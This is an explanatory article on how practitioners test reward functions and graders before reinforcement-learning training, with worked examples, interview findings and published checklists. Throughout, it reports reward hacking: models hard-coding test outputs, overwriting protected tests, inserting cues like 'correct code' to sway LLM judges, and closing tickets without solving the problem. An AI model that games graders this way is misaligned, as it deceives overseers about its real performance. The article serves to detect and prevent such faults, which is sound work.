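# How practitioners test and review reward functions before training

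## Reward functions and the ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. Companies that build large language models first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks such as mathematics, programming or filling in spreadsheets. The designers' intentions affect reinforcement learning only through the score, so if the reward function gives high scores to the wrong behaviour, the model learns that behaviour as efficiently as it would have learned the right one.

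OpenAI encountered a faulty reward function in 2016 with an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat repeatedly caught fire but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained more generally that rewarding steps toward a goal can change which strategy is best.

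Researchers call this reward hacking: earning reward without doing what the task's designers wanted. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a stricter test, under which average reward has to rise while performance on the intended task falls. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variety in which an automatic check supplies the score.)

### The training loop

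Suppose practitioners want to make a model better at writing small Python functions. One prompt is to write a function `median` that takes a list of numbers and returns the middle value in sorted order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. A short program runs the model's function on three lists and compares the results with stored answers. The program gives a score of 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. This program is the grader, and the prompt and grader together make up a task. The environment is the setting in which the model works, including its files and tools.

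The model attempts the prompt several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and rollouts differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The grader scores every rollout. Training software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the usual number of rollouts per prompt, and 64 for some hard tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that one recent open model was trained on 256 reasoning prompts at a time, with 16 rollouts each. That makes 4,096 scores per round, too many to check by hand.

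How strongly training favours a rollout depends on how it did against the others in its group. The most common open method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts at `median` pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a formal property of the method, and it wastes compute in practice. In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, an average of 55 percent of the problems contributed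 no signal because every rollout on them succeeded.

The opposite extreme is worse, because a model that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it.

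A grader that crashes and returns 0 for every rollout produces the same scores as a task that is too hard, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. The formula also gives rarer successes larger advantages. Each pass gets an advantage of +1 if half the group passes, but about +2.65 if only one rollout in eight does. A single attempt that happens to fool the grader on a hard task therefore gets more reinforcement than a legitimate solution to an easy one.

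### Three sorts of grader

The grader for `median` is a program, and so are the checkers that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key. Many papers call such a grader a verifier. Programs take little compute and grade consistently, but much work has no answer key.

To grade a research report or a medical explanation, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model, called an LLM judge, mark the answer against it. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, the judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts into one number, so the reward depends heavily on the judge's quality. The third kind of grader is a reward model, which developers train to predict how good a new answer is, using many comparisons in which a person or an AI chose the better of two answers.

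A single training programme may use all three. *Step 3.5 Flash* used rule-based programs for code and logic, a rubric judge for research reports, and a preference-trained model for open-ended answers. Each came with adjustments, any of which could contain a mistake. The rubric judge could mark a criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, but the middle mark often disagreed with expert preferences, so the developers converted the three marks into two. The preference model had a length penalty, and answers with fabricated citations got zero.

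Graders make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts wrong work; a false negative rejects correct work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report one comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives, while a language model doing the same job had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives. If the errors fall at random, the useful part of the training signal shrinks by a factor J:

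J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. When J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

### Five classes of failure

Gupta and Joshi sort grading errors by source: a wrong answer key, faulty extraction of the model's answer, a flaw in the checker itself, or access that lets the model alter the checker. Sorting by what goes wrong with the reward is more useful for deciding which check to run. The `median` task can fail in five ways, though a single bug sometimes fits two of them.

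The first way a reward function goes wrong is that the grader accepts wrong work. Say the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the three test lists are [1, 2, 3], [4, 4, 9] and [2, 5, 7, 8, 10]. All three are already sorted and have an odd length, so a function that returns the middle element without sorting passes. Given [9, 1, 4], it returns 1, but the median is 4. That function is an exploit, a particular piece of wrong work that the grader accepts. If the environment also lets the model edit the stored answers, doing so is a shorter exploit.

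How often a reward function makes an error matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, against 76 percent with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed. In a different experiment, on arithmetic, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its rate of correct answers ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean grader.

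The reverse failure is a grader that rejects correct work. Suppose it compares text and expects "2". A function that correctly averages two middle values and returns 2.0 scores zero. Training then steers the model away from a sound method or, if every rollout returns 2.0, teaches it nothing. When researchers rechecked 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, they found that 38.5 percent were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. The checkers had rejected these mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Models also adapt to such checkers. One model learned to answer in Chinese when its grader rejected English answers.

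Tests for code have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair need not share. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. OpenAI had picked problems that its o3 model often failed, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. SWE-bench Verified is also a benchmark for evaluating models, and the tests in training sets may be better or worse.

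A grader can also fail more subtly, by rewarding a side trait that often accompanies good answers. Suppose the designers of the `median` task add an LLM judge to give points for quality, and the judge favors helpful comments. Good programs usually have them, so the judge's scores look sensible on the first hundred examples. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, and comments are easier to produce than correct code. Hitting targets in CoastRunners was a trait of this kind, because a boat that races well hits many of them.

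Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how easily surface features sway a model judging code in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took correct and incorrect programs from a programming contest, stripped the comments, and inserted a line reading "correct code". The share of wrong Python programs accepted rose from about 37 to 49 percent for GPT-4o and from about 19 to 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing the variable names with random strings of 24 letters also made both models accept more wrong programs. These models are now old, and newer ones may not be swayed by the same cues, but the method is still in use. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests for a preference for length by attaching a long self-justifying note to one of two answers while leaving its code unchanged.

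In the fourth class, the grader reads something it should not see. If the judge of the `median` task receives the model's whole output, that includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. A rollout whose reasoning ends by claiming that the function handles every case may then outscore a rollout with an identical function and no such claim. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions, prevents this by extracting the prediction and sending only that to the judge, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot affect the score. A grader that is a program can have the same fault, for instance if it reads the number of passed tests from a file that the model can write to.

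Finally, the task may be unsolvable, or its prompt and reward may not match. The tests for `median` might require the function to return 0 for an empty list, even though the prompt doesn't mention this, or they might need a library that isn't installed. In OpenAI's audit, 18.8 percent of the problems had tests for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function while the tests covered three, and models often fixed only the described fault and so failed the tests. The `get_annotation` case shows that this kind of failure overlaps with wrongful rejection, since a longer prompt would have fixed it.

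An impossible task merely wastes computing power while every rollout fails, because every advantage is then zero. But if a rollout passes by guessing the unstated requirement, or by recalling it from earlier training, the formula strongly reinforces that rollout because successes on the task are rare. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on recalled release notes for the software.

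### Why check before training

A faulty grader scores every rollout of a task, and a task is usually used in more than one run. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the cost of these rollouts at $480 per run, assuming 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per rollout and a price of $15 per million tokens. If the task is used five times, the total is $2,400 for 320 rollouts. Barber and Denain, writing with the research group Epoch AI, compared this estimate with the price of the tasks themselves, which people in the industry mostly put at $200 to $2,000 each.

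The $2,400 was a projection made in August 2025 for a year ahead, and the same reasoning gave only about $500 at the time. It values computing power at the price customers pay, which may exceed a lab's own cost. Erdil and colleagues also work for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and gains if labs spend more on them. But even a fifth of the estimate would exceed the price of the cheapest tasks, and the estimate leaves out the harm from a model learning the wrong habit.

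A model's habit of exploiting a flawed grader can be hard to remove. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to rescue training by alternating a flawed grader with a perfectly reliable one. The reliable grader had to be used every two steps to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger that fooled the flawed one.

Waiting for the training logs to reveal a problem is risky too, because reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose a grader accepts 40 percent of rollouts and a tenth of those are wrong, so 36 percent of all rollouts are correct. Later it accepts 60 percent and half of those are wrong, so only 30 percent are correct. Reward has risen by half, and the log shows only that increase. Moya and colleagues proved a general version of this. They compared two cases with the same prompts, grader and starting model, where every accepted answer is correct in one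 case and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the grader's output, so it produces the same kind of record in both cases, and no monitor that relies on the record alone can tell them apart. The proof assumes that nobody supplies further information about correctness. An engineer can supply it by checking accepted answers directly, for example by running twenty accepted `median` functions on an unsorted list.

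A clean result before training is no guarantee either, because a grader's errors change as the model improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader working without an answer key caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model and 17 percent from a strong one. That is a reason to include strong models, deliberate attacks and some actual training among the checks:

- Review by checklist: a person reads the prompt, the grader and a sample of rollouts.
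- Calculation: the designer works out on paper which behaviour would earn the most.
- Unit tests and fuzzing: an engineer runs the grader on known right and wrong answers, then on many generated inputs.
- Attacks on code tests: people or models try to write wrong programs that pass.
- Tests of rubrics and judges: a tester alters answers in ways that should, or should not, move the score.
- Pilot runs: a team trains briefly, or on a small scale, and looks at what the model learned.
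- Environment review: a lab or its supplier inspects environments and graders before they enter training.

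## What practitioners say they check

Much of the public evidence on how companies check reward functions comes from practitioners' own accounts in interviews, surveys, blog posts and product manuals. In early 2026 Barber and Denain spoke by call with nine people and got written answers from nine more, at leading AI labs, newer model developers and start-ups that build training environments. Four others only checked whether the findings seemed plausible. The interviewees are anonymous, and Barber and Denain rarely say how many held a particular view.

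### What the interviewees look for

The interviewees consistently put resistance to reward hacking first, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One researcher described programming tasks built from a real project's history, where a careless setup lets the model look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. A founder of an environment company said "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

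They also check whether a task is possible. If every rollout fails, the task may be broken or just hard. To find out, one founder suggests a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without seeing the solution. If that person succeeds, the task is possible.

Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. These targets aren't equivalent, since one success in 128 is only 0.8 percent. A model with a true pass rate of 2 percent on a task will fail all of 64 rollouts about 27 percent of the time, and all of 128 about 8 percent of the time. In training with 16 rollouts per group, about 72 percent of the groups on that task would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them.

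People disagree about tasks that the model never passes. One interviewee would include some, because they may become learnable after training on easier ones, and would consider dropping tasks once the pass rate reached about 70 percent. By contrast, BestHub's *Decoding Anthropic's Agent Evaluation Methodology*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice on evaluation, treats a task with no success in 100 trials as probably broken. A blind solve would help settle whether such a task is broken or just too hard for the model at present.

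A pass rate doesn't show why rollouts passed, so somebody has to read the successful ones. If 3 of 128 rollouts succeed, the pass rate is 2.3 percent and the task meets the target, even if all three copied the fix from a later version of the code.

Finding people to do that carefully is difficult. A founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality is harder than recruiting. One researcher worried that contractors let language models write their tasks, and another complained that many simulated websites are hastily generated copies, too buggy to be useful.

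### Trial and error

"Many iterations" could mean a systematic search for exploits or repeated changes to the reward until the trained model looks right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the second practice among people who mostly worked on robots, games and small simulated worlds. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the agent after training, and only two had scored example attempts, the one method on the questionnaire that needs no training.

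Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one each for when the agent was only hungry, only thirsty, both or neither. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward function that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

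One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These values plausibly rank how good each state is, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, while a trip to the food risks a string of −1s on the way back, so the best strategy is to drink forever. Most participants (83 percent) had talked about rewards as if they only ranked states.

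Participants could easily have missed these mistakes in a quick trial. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the submitted functions encouraged the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when the corners were opposite. Participants also tended to fit the reward to the training method they were using. Of 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms.

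All but one of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study were students, and the study's grid of 16 or 36 squares is far simpler than a language model's environment. But the researchers could compare the participants' submissions with a known right answer, which an interviewer can't do. Several of these researchers also devised eight sanity checks for driving rewards and applied them to published reward functions.

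### Faults in bought environments

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, described the buyer's side in a June 2026 guest post for the newsletter *Latent Space*. In one example, a simulated sales database under heavy load returns data that is several minutes old. The model makes a sensible decision based on that data, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In a customer-support example, the reward depends on a ticket's status changing from open to resolved, so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. In a third, a coding model learns to hard-code the outputs that its tests expect.

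Auriel W lists five more faults:

- A slow request returns a default value instead of an error.
- Data left over from one rollout affects the next.
- Rounding gives excellent and mediocre work the same reward.
- The simulated data is cleaner than real data.
- The simulation offers actions that the real product lacks, or lacks actions that it offers.

Reading the grader's code would not reveal most of these problems. The fault in the sales environment is in the database and appears only under load, so the grader itself may be flawless. Auriel W therefore recommends testing an environment with as much traffic as the real product receives.

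The post also recommends fixing the environment before blaming the model if the environment fails more than 5 percent of the time. Auriel W gives no data to support that threshold, and even a 5 percent failure rate can harm training. If 5 percent of rollouts crash at random and score zero, 56 percent of groups of 16 will contain at least one crash. Training may then discourage an approach that would have worked.

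Auriel's earlier post, *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, gives a ten-point checklist for reading rollouts. Several points concern the environment, such as whether the reader could have solved the task with the same information, whether the model was at fault for a low score, and whether the model's own tests agree with the reference tests. In one sample rollout, the model's code passed all its own tests but failed the reference tests. Other points concern the model's behaviour, such as requirements it skipped without saying so, padding it added to score better on a rubric, or anything the reader has never seen before.

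Reading ten rollouts takes Auriel about 90 minutes. At that speed, reading all 4,096 rollouts from one training round would take over 600 hours, so a reviewer has to choose a sample. If one rollout in a hundred uses an exploit, a random sample of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Choosing from the high-scoring rollouts improves the odds, because a successful exploit earns a high score.

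Reading transcripts can also show that an apparent improvement is false. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Buleandra, an Anthropic employee, was about to report a large gain by a new model. The transcripts showed that the model had started limiting how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a bug in the test environment. Much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the bug.

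Auriel presents the checklist as a personal view, and both posts focus on what went wrong. The posts are good evidence that these faults occur, but they don't show what share of bought environments have them.

### A published checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public checklist, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is based on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, reports of earlier bugs and general practice in software testing. The checklist is meant for benchmarks that evaluate AI agents, but developers use the same kinds of environments and graders in training.

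Ten of its 43 items concern the task:

1. State which versions of tools the model should use.
2. Make sure that outside services are available and won't block the model for making too many requests.
3. Detect interruptions to those services and stop the evaluation.
4. Clear away everything left by earlier tasks.
5. Keep the answers out of the model's reach.
6. Freeze the environment so that it doesn't change later.
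7. Verify the reference answers.
8. Verify the task's set-up.
9. Provide a program that solves the task automatically.
10. Investigate odd results in trial runs, such as a model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones.

Another twenty concern the grader, and which of them apply depends on how it works:

| How the grader works | What to check |
|---|---|
| Compares text with a stored answer | It accepts equivalent wording and harmless extra words. If it only searches for the answer within a longer text, it also notices words such as "not", rejects a list of every possible answer, and uses answers that are hard to guess. |
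| Asks an LLM judge | There is evidence that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and it resists manipulation. |
| Runs unit tests | Someone has verified the tests, and a measure such as code coverage supports their quality. |
| Uses fuzzing | The inputs include edge cases, cover all relevant variations and actually affect the output. |
| Tests a whole program | The tests use every relevant part and give the same result each time. |
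| Inspects the final state of the environment | It accepts every correct final state, checks things that should not have changed, and can't be satisfied by a trivial change. |
| Extracts a final answer from the model's reasoning | The prompt states the required format, and guessing rarely works. |
| Computes a quality score | The model can't raise the score without doing the task. |

The remaining 13 items cover what a benchmark's developers should publish, including its known flaws and the statistical uncertainty of its results.

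Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the grading in seven and with the reporting in all ten. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response to them is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some faults lowered scores instead. In OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section.

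They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark from the same research group in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One of its graders searched a database log for the word SLEEP, as a sign that the agent had made the database pause. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. In another part, agents passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that agents could directly reach a server that was supposed to be restricted. Success fell by 10 percent after the researchers closed that route.

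This is some evidence that the checklist helps, but its authors were repairing their own benchmark and had no comparison group working without the checklist. Other researchers have since used it to assess their own work. According to the self-assessment in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a pilot study exposed shortcuts that the final design closed. The main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

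### Tools for testing a grader

Some companies let customers train models with their own graders and provide tools for testing the graders first. OpenAI's *Graders* describes one command that validates a grader's definition and another that runs the grader on an answer the customer supplies. OpenAI can report errors from that run, including a crash in the grader's code and an answer the grader can't parse.

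A grader can avoid all these errors and still score answers incorrectly. The placeholder code in OpenAI's documentation runs without errors but gives every answer a score of 1.0. In a sample test, a grader that measures spelling similarity gives roughly three-quarters of full credit to the answer "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" when the reference answer is "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". A person has to look at the score to tell that something is wrong.

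OpenAI also recommends a more demanding test for LLM judges, which is to check that the judge's scores put a set of answers in the same order as experts did. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds conditions for the task. Experts working independently, with only the information the model gets, should agree on the answer. The untrained model should score between the minimum and maximum, and it should not be able to earn reward by guessing. The guide's own example does not meet this last condition. Half the reward depends on choosing among three labels, so a model that picks one at random gets a sixth of the full reward on average.

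OpenAI is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The only model for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026. Microsoft and AWS document similar tools. Microsoft's *Validate a grader* describes a command that checks a grader's definition, and AWS's *RFT evaluation* explains how to score a model with a custom reward function before training.

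Google gives advice on rewards for AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The model's weights don't change, but a bad score misleads the search in much the same way. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* starts with an objective made of several weighted scores:

objective = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃

If S₂ is the easiest to raise, AlphaEvolve may concentrate on it and neglect the others. Google Cloud suggests lowering its weight, calculating the objective for a few possible outcomes, and using two or three trial runs to set the weights. A related problem arises when the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty for breaking a constraint. If breaking the constraint adds 10 to the score and 2 to the penalty, the weight on the penalty must exceed 5 for breaking the constraint to lower the objective. The third risk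 is that AlphaEvolve finds inputs on which the evaluator gives falsely high scores, so Google Cloud recommends checking the winning programs on data that the search never used.

Two or three runs are better than none, but Booth and colleagues observed that weights may work in a few easy cases and fail in harder ones.

Google Cloud also suggests five technical safeguards: rejecting programs that use certain risky functions, confirming that the program changed only the part it was allowed to change, running it twice to check that the output is the same, keeping the scoring code where the model can't access it, and treating programs that finish within microseconds as suspect, since they may contain hard-coded answers. The timing check suits only heavy computations, because a legitimate function for finding the median of three numbers also finishes in microseconds.

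### One checklist, applied to a task

Nine checks recur across these sources:

| Check | Who recommends it |
|---|---|
| A person can solve the task with only the information the model gets | Barber and Denain's interviewees, Auriel, OpenAI |
| A known correct answer gets full credit | Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI |
| The grader doesn't penalise other correct work | Zhu and colleagues, Auriel |
| Guessing or trivial actions don't earn the reward | Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI |
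| The model can't see the answers or tamper with the grading | Barber and Denain's interviewees, Zhu and colleagues, Google Cloud |
| Nothing carries over from one rollout to the next | Zhu and colleagues, Auriel W |
| The same work gets the same score each time | Zhu and colleagues, Google Cloud, OpenAI |
| The model passes sometimes, but not always | Barber and Denain's interviewees, OpenAI |
| Someone reads rollouts, especially surprising ones | Zhu and colleagues, Auriel |

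Suppose a supplier offers a customer-support task in a simulated billing system. According to the prompt, a customer paid twice in March, and the model must return the duplicate payment and close the ticket. The grader gives 1 if the ticket is closed and the database contains a $40 refund to that customer, and 0 otherwise.

The reviewer first runs the supplier's reference solution, which correctly scores 1. A colleague then tries the task without seeing that solution. She notices that the second payment is still pending and cancels it, so the customer gets the money back without a refund, but the grader gives her 0. The reviewer can change the grader to accept a cancellation, or change the prompt to require a refund.

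Deciding what counts as correct can take judgement. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its Opus 4.5 model failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, even though the model's solution was better for the customer.

Next, the reviewer looks for ways to pass without doing the task correctly. Doing nothing gets 0. Refunding $40 to every customer and closing the ticket gets 1, because the grader doesn't check the other accounts. The reviewer also finds that the model's login can write directly to the table of refunds, so the model could add a false entry without using the billing system. Then the reviewer runs the reference solution and starts a second rollout. The refund from the reference solution is still in the database, so closing the ticket is now enough to pass.

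After fixing all this, the reviewer grades the same finished rollout several times and gets the same score each time. The team then runs the model 64 times, and three rollouts pass, a rate of 4.7 percent. In one of the three, the model refunded the duplicate payment but also refunded a legitimate $25 payment by the same customer. The repaired grader passed this rollout because it checks other customers' accounts but not the rest of this one. The true pass rate is 3.1 percent, and the grader needs another repair.

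### What self-report cannot show

These checks recur across sources, which shows some agreement about what practitioners should do, but not how often they do it. Barber and Denain don't report what share of tasks get a blind solve or how many rollouts a reviewer reads before approving a task. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to describe their checks as thorough, and product manuals only tell customers what to do.

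Even capable teams miss basic steps. Researchers at OpenAI built SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and put its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite the tests without the password, which let it score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs. The developers had evidently thought about keeping the tests away from the model, and might well have ticked "tests protected" on a checklist.

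Practitioners' accounts cannot establish whether the checks work. A team that stops seeing reward hacking after many iterations may have removed all the exploits or only the ones its reviewers can recognise. To find out which, someone has to put known bugs into graders and count how many the reviewers find, or train models on checked and unchecked tasks and compare what the models learn.

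## What can be checked by calculation alone

Practitioners can find some faults in a reward function with arithmetic, before training a model. One participant in Booth and colleagues' grid-world study chose rewards under which an agent that stayed at the water would collect about 60 points in 200 steps. Comparing that total with the total for an agent that went to eat could have exposed the mistake in a few minutes.

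Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks in this spirit. A sound reward function should meet all of these conditions:

1. Shaping: the reward pays for outcomes, such as arriving, and not for a supposed way of achieving them, such as keeping to the middle of the lane.
2. Preference order: when people agree that one drive is better than another, the better drive earns more.
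3. Risk: the reward tolerates no more risk than people do.
4. Loopholes: if a trained agent misbehaves, the misbehaviour doesn't raise its reward.
5. Missing attributes: every outcome that matters affects the reward.
6. Redundant attributes: no outcome counts twice, as damage to the car would if the reward penalised both collisions and repair costs.
7. Trial and error: the designer didn't simply adjust the reward until the trained agent looked right.
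8. Full description: the designer has written down the reward, the discount factor (which makes later rewards count for less), the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt.

A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is only a warning. Check 4 needs a trained agent, but the others need only the reward function and some knowledge of how its designer arrived at it.

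Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Thirteen of the 19 used rewards for following rules of thumb, such as steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. For nine of the ten papers, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total than the parked car. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions.

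These were research projects, so the figures don't describe cars on public roads. But the designers were specialists publishing at respected venues, and they could have compared two imaginary drives in very little time.

### The indifference point

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still encourage reckless driving. Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when:

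p·100 + (1 − p)·(−50) = 0

If a successful trip earns 100 points and a crash loses 50, a car with probability p of success earns an average of 100p − 50(1 − p) points per trip. This is zero when p = 1/3, so above that success rate, driving earns more on average than staying still. For example, a car that succeeded on 34 trips and crashed on 66 would earn 3,400 − 3,300 = 100 points, while a car that never moved would earn 0.

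Knox and colleagues converted the indifference point into a distance. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, the distance driven per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. With p = 1/3 this is exactly one trip length, so on 10-kilometre trips the reward tolerates a crash every 10 kilometres. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply.)

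To make driving worthwhile only above a success rate of 99.99 percent, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to 999,900. One objection is that an unskilled agent would then learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

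The same calculation works for a language model that can either answer a question or decline. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and a refusal earn 0, the indifference point is 0, and the model should guess however unsure it is. If a wrong answer earns −3 instead, the expected reward for answering is p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This equals 0 at p = 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A designer who wants a different threshold can set p to that value and solve for the penalty.

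### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

Designers often reward intermediate steps because success at the end of a long task is too rare to learn from. This is reward shaping, and one form of it is provably safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward R:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions sum to γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation), so an agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) recount in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, they also proved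 that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some task.

Suppose a coding agent gets a point whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can collect 50 points by breaking and repairing the same function 50 times. If the reward is instead potential-based, with the number of passing tests as the potential and γ equal to 1, the agent loses a point each time it breaks the function and only regains that point when it repairs it.

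If the shaping potential is the number of passing tests, an agent that stops with eight of ten passing keeps eight points for an unfinished job, which the designer may or may not want. To leave the original goal unchanged, the designer must give every final situation the same potential. The shaping then adds the same total to every attempt at a given prompt. GRPO would remove that total when it subtracts the group's average, so this kind of shaping helps only if the training method gives credit for individual steps.

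### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer may have a reward they trust but can't afford to use in training, along with a cheaper substitute. Comparing the two number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first puts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

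C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E means an average over situations S and S′ and actions A that the tester draws at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. The tester then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

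D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Potential-based shaping, multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant to it all leave the distance unchanged. Disregarding a constant is safe in the endless tasks that Gleave and colleagues analysed, but when an agent can finish a task early, a constant bonus for every step rewards it for delaying.

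EPIC can reveal a difference between rewards that training would not show. In one small grid, two rewards led to the same best route as long as every move succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the agent sometimes slipped, only one of the rewards favoured a detour away from a cliff.

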